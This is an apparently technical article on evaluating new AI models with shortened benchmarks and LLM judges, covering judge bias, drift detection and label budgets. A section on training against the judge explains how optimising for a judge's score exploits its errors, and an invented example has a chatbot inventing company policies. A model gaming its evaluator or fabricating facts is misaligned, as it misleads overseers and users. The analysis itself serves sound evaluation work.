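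Suppose half of a benchmark tests recall and half tests long calculations. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the difficulties estimated from the source models' results are 0 for recall items and 2 for calculations. A new model gets 60% of the recall items right and, because of a new training method, 90% of the calculations, so its true score is 75%. If the evaluator tests it only on recall items, its estimated ability is about 0.4, which gives a predicted score of 17% on the calculations and 38% overall. A random sample from the whole benchmark would include calculations and avoid this mistake.

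Which problems are harder can also change when models get more attempts. Bowyer and colleagues point this out for coding tests that count a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. For example, every model might solve one problem on 10% of its attempts, while half the models always solve a second problem and the other half never do. With one attempt, the average success rates are 10% and 50%. With 64 attempts, they are 99.9% and 50%, so the first problem is now the easier one.

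It is less clear how often the order changes in practice. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites earlier research that found the better of two classifiers usually gets right most of what the weaker one gets right. If language models follow the same pattern, the order of difficulty should be fairly stable. That would help with item records but make the problem with weak judges worse.

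### Milder tests and smaller errors

For methods based on score records, it mattered much less whether the new model came from an unfamiliar developer than whether it was more capable than the source models. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole model families, such as Qwen or Google's models, without restricting the source models to weak ones, mRMR's error was 1.9 points, the same as in the ordinary test on these benchmarks.

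This helps explain the small errors that *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for shortened versions of more than 100 benchmarks. On models not used to choose the items, the average error was between 0.2 and 2 points, and the rank correlation with the full benchmarks was about 0.98.

ZipBench needs results from only six "anchor" models, chosen for their widely separated accuracies. It combines the anchors' results by majority vote to create virtual models, and keeps those that fill gaps in the range of accuracy. It then uses item response theory to group the items and keeps one from each group. The virtual models' accuracies must fall between those of the weakest and strongest anchors, so they add no information about models above that range. The test models were new to the method but not necessarily stronger than the best anchor. The published errors are averages over the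 test models, which could hide larger errors for the strongest.

The shortened benchmarks are also fairly large, averaging 20% to 40% of the original size. For GPQA, the larger of two versions keeps 504 of 1,192 questions and has an average error of 1.2 points. A random sample of the same size would have an average error of at most about 1.4 points, so choosing the questions carefully helped little. It helped substantially on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where ZipBench's error with 528 of 1,055 problems was 0.3 points, compared with at most about 1.2 for a random sample.

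ZipBench's results do not contradict those of Bowyer and colleagues, because the two studies measured different shifts. Only Bowyer and colleagues deliberately kept the strongest models out of the source data.

### A judge weaker than the model it marks

Score records are misleading because they contain no models like the target. A judge model has access to the target's outputs but may not be capable enough to identify the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can even rank models in reverse order.

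Take questions with two possible answers, and use the judge's own answers as the key. Suppose every target model is right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes when it is wrong. If the judge's accuracy is A and a target's is p, the target's answers match the judge's on all the questions the judge gets right. They also match on all the questions the target gets wrong, because the judge must be wrong there too, and only one wrong answer is possible. The target's judged score is therefore

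A + (1 − p).

A judge that is 80% accurate gives a score of 95% to a target model whose true accuracy is 85%, but only 85% to one whose true accuracy is 95%. The better model scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

Dorner and colleagues illustrated this on MMLU by using GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, to mark Claude Sonnet and several artificially improved versions of it, made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. In a more realistic test, they had Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, mark ten leading models. The resulting ranking was far from correct, though not completely reversed.

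High agreement with people does not rule out such errors. If a judge agrees with the true verdicts on a share r of a model's outputs, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The judge could score one model too high and another too low, so only models more than 2(1 − r) apart are sure to be ranked correctly. At 85% agreement, they must be more than 30 points apart. To be sure of ranking two models 2 points apart correctly, an evaluator would need a judge with agreement above 99% on both. Most judges will do better than the worst case, but an evaluator cannot tell how much better from the agreement rate alone.

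### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Fresh human labels on randomly chosen outputs can correct the judge's bias, but they do not make a weak judge more informative. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the target model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs.

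A short proof starts by dividing the outputs into four groups. Each letter stands for one group's share of all outputs, so the letters add up to 1.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | a | b |
| Bad outputs | c | d |

Let a be the share of the target model's outputs that are good and that the judge passes, b the share that are good but that the judge fails, and d the share that are bad and that the judge fails. The target's true pass rate is a + b, and the judge is right on a share a + d of the outputs. If the judge is right no more often than the target, then a + d ≤ a + b, so d ≤ b, and at least half of the outputs that the judge fails are good.

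The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is

ρ² = (ad − bc)² / [ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ].

If the correlation is positive, ad − bc is at most ad. Replacing it with ad gives

ρ² ≤ a/(a + b) × d/(c + d) × a/(a + c) × d/(b + d).

None of the four fractions can exceed 1, and the last is at most one half because d ≤ b, so ρ² is at most one half. With pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² is the largest share of labels that an unbiased correction can save in a large sample, so the saving is at most 50%.

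This proof requires pass-or-fail labels and verdicts, a random sample of labelled outputs, and a judge that is right no more often than the target. The same limit holds for judges with a negative correlation, provided they are right at least half the time, because a must then be at least as large as c and a similar argument applies. Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for judges that give graded scores.

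The condition concerns how accurately the judge marks answers, which can differ from how accurately it answers the questions itself. If the judge marks by comparing the target's answer with its own, the two accuracies are equal for questions with two possible answers. With more possible answers, the judge may mark more accurately than it answers. Suppose the judge and the target both get the same 60% of questions right and give different wrong answers to the rest. The judge would then mark every answer correctly, because its answer matches the target's only when both are right, although it is no better at the questions than the target. An evaluator should therefore measure the judge's agreement with human verdicts instead of relying on its benchmark score.

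Few judges come close to the 50% limit. Suppose the target passes 90% of the time, and the judge misses half the bad outputs and wrongly fails an equal number of good ones. The judge is then right on 90% of the outputs, but ρ² is only 0.20. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above 50%, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The saving can fall even if the judge does not get worse. The table shows this for a judge that is right on 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, with targets of increasing quality. The label counts are for a 3-point margin of error and a very large pool.

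| True pass rate | Labels without the judge | Labels with the judge | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,070 | 380 | 64% |
| 75% | 800 | 340 | 57% |
| 90% | 380 | 230 | 39% |
| 95% | 200 | 150 | 25% |

As the target model improves, the judge has more good outputs to fail by mistake and fewer bad ones to catch. The total number of labels needed still falls, because a rate near 100% is easier to estimate. But the differences between models also shrink as they approach 100%, and detecting smaller differences requires a smaller margin of error and therefore more labels.

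### Judges from before reasoning models

A target model can be more capable than the source models and still work the same way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests that, for some judges, a change in how models work matters more than a rise in ability.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how well it would do on hard ones. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as references for the next. They counted an item as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The methods received only transcripts of correctly solved easy items, so they could not use the number of right answers. The researchers measured each target model's true ability on the harder items, using an item response scale.

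The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares the target's transcript with a reference model's. The method then uses the reference models' known abilities to convert the results into an estimate of the target's ability. On 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26. The error was 1.01 when a language model scored each transcript separately, and 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target the average ability of the reference models.

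The other methods became less accurate as the targets moved further beyond the strongest reference model, but pairwise judging did not. It also beat the baseline on all six closed models in a coding test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge could not see their reasoning. The baseline is weak because it assumes that new models are no better on average than those from the previous six months. A baseline that added the usual rate of progress would have been harder to beat.

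The method failed badly in early 2025, when the targets first included reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities the method underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If a reasoning model had an even chance of solving an item with a discrimination of 1, underestimating its ability by 2.5 units would lower the predicted chance to 8%.

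Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, but the difference could be due to chance. So the unfamiliar length and style of the transcripts may explain some of the failure, but not all of it. The researchers conclude that the relationship between a model's transcripts and its ability had changed.

This may also explain why the method worked later. Five of the eight models from early 2025 were reasoning models, so the judge then had references that worked similarly to the new targets. Later models were more capable, but not unfamiliar in the same sense. The arrival of reasoning models does not account for every failure, however. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year tests in mathematics and science, including mathematics in early 2026.

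Unlike mRMR, which did well on new model families and badly on stronger models, pairwise judging did well on stronger models of a familiar kind and badly on a new kind. This difference is useful when deciding what to reuse, because neither method gave any indication that its estimates were wrong. The true abilities in these tests came from benchmark answers, so it is uncertain whether pairwise judging would extend as well to human opinions of writing or advice.

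### When the human reference is the weaker one

A more capable model can also be more accurate than the human-written answers used to score it. The formula for reversed rankings applies to a human answer key as well as to a judge. Suppose a key for yes-or-no questions is right 95% of the time, and two models are right wherever the key is. If their true accuracies are 96% and 99%, their scores against the key are 99% and 96%. The better model scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions that the key gets wrong.

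Wrong labels caused similar problems in the active testing experiments on film reviews, where Llama-2 70B was often right and the recorded label was wrong. Wrong labels can account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes, because it makes few real ones, but they account for only a small part of a weak model's.

In translation, BLEU and many other automatic measures compare a system's output with a reference written by a person. If the system's wording is clearer than the translator's, its output matches the reference less closely and gets a lower score. A metric that compares the translation with the source text avoids this problem, but it may have been trained on people's ratings of weaker translations.

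Fresh labels help when the old reference is the problem, because people can judge the new output directly, but only if they can still judge it reliably. Dorner and colleagues observe that experts find it increasingly difficult to evaluate new models. Suppose 95% of a new model's answers are correct, and the experts accept every correct answer but miss half the mistakes, so they pass 97.5% of the answers. A judge corrected with their labels then gives an unbiased estimate of the experts' pass rate, not of the share of correct answers. More labels of the same kind make the estimate more precise but leave it 2.5 points too high.

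More careful labelling can reduce this error, for instance if experts take more time or check each step of an answer. These labels cost more, and old labels from quicker checks may not follow the same standard.

### Training the target against the judge

A target's outputs may also change because its developer used the judge in training. Reward models were designed for training. The developer scores a model's responses with the reward model, then trains the model to produce more responses like those with high scores. If an evaluator then uses the same reward model as a judge, the target has already been trained to score highly on it.

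Choosing the best of several responses has a similar effect and is easier to calculate. Suppose the judge's score for each response is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then ρ² is 0.5, and using the judge can save half the labels.

Now suppose the developer generates 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen responses score about 2.5 on average. Since quality and error contribute equally to the score, only half of that, about 1.25, comes from better quality. The other half comes from choosing responses that the judge overrates. An evaluator who trusts the judge would conclude that the improvement was twice as large as it was.

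The judge also becomes less informative about the responses that remain. They all have high scores, so the judge cannot detect most of the remaining variation in quality. For the chosen responses, ρ² is about 0.23, so the label saving falls from 50% to 23%. Correcting with fresh random labels would remove the bias but not restore the lost saving.

Real training can have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how hard the developer optimises for the judge's score and whether the judge's errors follow patterns that a model can learn. For example, a judge that consistently favours long answers is easier to exploit than one whose mistakes are random. The judge's error rates measured on source models may also be wrong for the target if only the target was trained against that judge, because it will have learned to produce the kinds of bad output that the judge passes.

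Using a different judge for evaluation avoids the direct conflict but may not remove the problem completely. Two judges trained on the same human preferences can share a weakness, such as a bias toward confident answers. A target trained against one of them could then get inflated scores from both.

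## Keeping the evaluation sound over several generations

A new model does not make all the earlier evaluation work useless. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an update reopens only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Evaluators can often keep task definitions, scoring procedures and reference standards, but they need new evidence about the outputs if the model has changed materially. Applied to an evaluation with a judge, this gives the following rules:

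| What changed | What the evaluator can keep | What the evaluator must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Prompts, rubric, labels on inputs | Pass rate, judge's correlation and average error |
| Judge's version or prompt | Human labels on the current model's outputs | Judge's scores on those outputs |
| Labelling guidelines | Outputs | Human labels, including old ones used in comparisons |
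| Kinds of request users make | Rubric, trained raters | Everything that depends on the pool |

The case in the second row saves the most work. If only the judge changes, the new judge can rescore the outputs that are already labelled, and people don't need to label anything more, as long as the new judge did not learn from those labels.

### The procedure for a new model

1. Freeze the judge's version, prompt and settings.
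2. Draw a random pilot sample from the new model's outputs.
3. Have people label the pilot without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Estimate the correlation between the human labels and the verdicts.
5. Set the total number of labels.
6. Draw the remaining outputs at random and have people label them.
7. Correct the judge's average with all the labels, including the pilot's.
8. When the estimate is final, decide which labels join the judge's next training set.

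Freezing the judge can be difficult when another company hosts it, because the provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes to detect such updates by having the judge regularly rescore an anchor set of old outputs with fixed human labels. Since the outputs and labels never change, only a change in the judge can systematically move the gap between its scores and the human labels.

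Li's test works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and keeps betting that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An evaluator who treats 20 as the alarm level can therefore check after every score and keep the chance of a false alarm within 5%. Repeating an ordinary significance test that often creates many chances for a false alarm, and in Li's experiments it raised one in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. The betting test detected a real switch of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs.

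A frozen judge gives old outputs the same scores even if it cannot tell the new model's good answers from its bad ones. *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" as a loss of agreement with people that can occur while the judge stays the same. Detecting this drift requires fresh human labels on the new model's outputs.

People should give those labels before they see the judge's verdict, because it might influence them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a rule at Meta, where the judge and a first reviewer assess each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both verdicts and the judge's reasoning, then decides. This lets skilled reviewers focus on disputed cases, but it can miss mistakes that the judge and the first reviewer share. The final labels may also agree with the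 judge too often, so the first reviewer's labels are safer for estimating the correlation.

### What a pilot can tell

With 100 labels and an observed correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, though this is only approximate for pass-or-fail labels. The label saving in a large pool is the square of the correlation, so it could be anywhere from 11% to 40%. An evaluation that would take 1,070 labels without a judge might need between 640 and 950 with one. A pilot of 400 labels would narrow the range of savings to between 18% and 32%.

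The evaluator can deal with this by collecting labels in stages. People label a first batch of 640 outputs, the evaluator calculates the margin of error, and people label more if the margin is still too wide. The decision to stop should depend only on the margin, not on whether the estimate looks good. Using the first batch to decide the total number of labels adds a slight bias, roughly 0.1 percentage points or less in the example below.

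The pilot should also measure the judge's average error, which the correlation does not show. A change in this error makes the uncorrected average wrong even if the correlation stays the same. If the correlation falls, the corrected estimate needs more labels.

A small pilot can reveal only large average errors in the judge's scores. If the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of outputs, 100 human labels measure its average error to within about 10 percentage points.

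*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a way to check whether this error differs between models. The method is a regression in which a score depends on who gave it, which model wrote the answer, and the combination of the two. If the combination affects the score, the judge is more generous to one model than to another, compared with human raters. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data.

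### Rare harmful outputs

A judge can correlate well with people's judgments and still miss every dangerous output. Suppose people fail 21% of a model's outputs, 20% for ordinary mistakes and 1% because they are dangerous. A judge that passes 95% of the good outputs and catches 90% of both kinds of failure has a correlation of 0.82 with people. If it still catches 90% of the ordinary mistakes but none of the dangerous outputs, the correlation falls only to 0.79. A pilot of 100 labels could not detect that difference, and it has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous output at all.

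Surrogates also save few labels when the aim is to estimate how often a rare event occurs. Chen, Guo and Li tested this on skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best surrogate scored a random melanoma image higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time. But it only reduced the number of labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296, because the squared correlation between its scores and the labels was below 0.05.

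Finding no harmful outputs in a sample does not prove that the model never produces them, as Reynolds points out. If none of 200 labeled outputs is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labeled outputs, none of them harmful.

Harmful outputs need a separate estimate. People can label a large share of the outputs that a filter flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find harmful outputs the filter missed. The evaluator weights the results from each group by that group's share of all outputs.

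Separate estimates also help when a problem affects only one topic. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality on one of them, even when the stronger of two judges scored 30% of the items. With the same budget, a monitor that tested each topic separately detected the drop.

### An invented example with three generations

In this invented example, each new version of a company's support chatbot answers the same 10,000 customer questions, and people pass or fail a random sample of the answers. The company wants to estimate the pass rate with a 95% margin of error of 3 percentage points. Its judge cut the number of human labels needed for earlier models by about a third, and it stays frozen throughout. For simplicity, we assume that the pilots of 100 labels estimate the correlations correctly.

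| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers the judge passes | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 25% | 45% | 88% |
| Correlation with people | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Labels needed without the judge | 900 | 730 | 840 |
| Labels needed with the judge | 610 | 630 | 840 |
| Corrected estimate | 70.3% | 77.3% | 73.5% |
| Judge's verdicts alone | 67.0% | 76.2% | 90.9% |

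In the first generation, the saving remains 32%. People pass 71.0% of the 610 labelled answers. The judge passes 68.2% of the same answers but only 67.0% of all 10,000, so the sample was slightly easier than the pool. With λ at 0.57, the correction lowers the estimated pass rate by 0.7 points.

The second model's bad answers are better written, and the judge passes almost half of them. The saving shrinks to 14%, but the judge's average is only about 1 point from the corrected estimate, because the bad answers it passes and the good ones it fails happen to be almost equal in number. A company that watched only the averages would think the judge was working better than before.

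The third model writes long, confident answers that sometimes include made-up company policies, and the judge passes nearly all of them. The pilot correlation is 0.06, and even the top of the 95% interval would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 6%, so the company plans to collect 840 labels, the number it would need without a judge. The judge's scores alone would have shown a rise of 15 points, although the human labels suggest that quality fell.

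Correcting the verdicts with the first generation's error rates would not have helped. For the second model, this correction gives 85%, which looks plausible but is 8 points above the corrected estimate. For the third, it gives 110%, which is impossible and so shows that the old rates no longer apply.

### Comparing one generation with the next

The corrected estimates put the third model 3.8 points below the second, but the margin on that difference is 4.2 points. The company can narrow that margin by reusing the 630 questions on which people have already judged the second model. Those questions were drawn at random, so they are also a random sample for the third model. The company uses them as 630 of its 840 questions and adds 210 new ones.

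The second model passed and the third failed on 71 of the shared questions, while the reverse happened on 46. The net decline is 25 questions, or 4.0 points, which now exceeds the margin of 3.4 points. The judge cannot narrow the margin further because its verdicts on the third model contain almost no information.

Paired results also show changes that cancel out in the average. Here the verdict changed on 117 questions, almost 19%, though the pass rate moved only 4 points. Reynolds gives a real case in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the overall score was under 1 point, while the median of the average change per question was almost 7 points.

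The comparison is fair only if people still apply the same standard and the developers did not train the third model on the reused questions. To check the standard, the company can mix some of the second model's answers into the new batch and see whether people give them the same verdicts as before. The third model passes 73.0% of the reused questions and 74.8% of the new ones, so there is no sign that the developers trained it on the reused ones.

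### When retraining the judge pays for itself

By the end of the third evaluation, the company has 2,080 human labels and can retrain its judge without collecting more. The number of later evaluations needed to recover the cost is

retraining cost / (price per label × labels needed without a judge × rise in the saving).

Suppose a label costs $5 and retraining costs $2,000, including tests of the new judge. If retraining brings the saving back to 30%, each later evaluation of this size needs about 250 fewer labels and costs $1,260 less. Retraining pays for itself by the second of these evaluations, provided the new judge still works on the model being evaluated. If labels cost 8 cents each, recovering the cost of retraining would take about 100 evaluations.

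Retraining after the second generation would have brought a smaller gain, because the old judge was still saving 14%. Recovering the cost would have taken four evaluations, and the judge might have learned little about invented policies from the second model's answers.

The company could also retrain the judge during an evaluation, but then it has to divide the fresh labels between training and correction. If 200 of the third generation's 840 labels go to training, 24% fewer remain for the correction. To break even on that evaluation, the retrained judge must account for 24% of the variation in human labels, a correlation of about 0.49.

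Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, calculate the best way to divide human labels between fine-tuning a language model and correcting its estimates, based on how quickly the model improves with more training labels. In tests on wine ratings, their method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings. They train the model to make its errors vary as little as possible, even if its predictions are consistently too high or too low, because the correction removes a constant bias. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 22% to 42% compared with ordinary training. With very few labels, improving the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. They did not test a change of model generation.

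Whenever the company retrains the judge, it should keep the anchor set and some recent labels out of the training data so that it can test the new judge before freezing it.

### Documented practice

Meta first audited its judge's verdicts on live conversations after using the judge for more than a year. Luo and Gao report that, for failures caused by the agent's own limitations, the judge's Youden's J was −0.022, about what random verdicts would give. Tests of the judge's separate parts had looked acceptable. Over three further audits, J rose to 0.55, compared with 0.61 for human reviewers. Luo and Gao do not give margins of error. Several things changed at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

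They recommend measuring J again after any change to the product, its users' requests, the guidelines, or the judge's prompt or underlying model. Meta regularly renews the reference labels it uses to test its reviewers and keeps a separate, fixed set for testing new versions of the judge.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes Netflix's weekly check of the LLM judges that review its short explanations of why it recommends a title. At least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week, and the majority verdict counts as correct. An alert goes off if a judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. Staff would then retune the judge, review the new version and keep the old one in case they need to restore it. Netflix also adds the new labels to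 the judge's training pool.

The threshold depends on how much the raters differ, so it does not penalise a judge for texts that people also find hard. But a standard deviation from as few as three raters is very uncertain, and a much worse judge could pass in a week when the raters differ widely. No alert went off during the five-week online test, so Netflix has not yet tried automatic retuning in live use. The weekly sample deliberately includes more new titles, so its plain average would not estimate the quality of all the texts.

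The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system built on language models, whose developers check the judge at each major update. Experts label recent outputs, and the developers compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. If the judge has become substantially worse, they fine-tune it on the new labels. Of the three, this comes closest to the procedure above, but the report's description does not mention a random pilot or a corrected estimate.

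Public reports on leading models often leave out details of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that the system card for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Laboratories may therefore check their judges on each new model without saying so. The reporting format that Reuel and colleagues propose would not necessarily reveal these checks, because it leaves pilot runs and decisions made before an evaluation to separate preregistration records.
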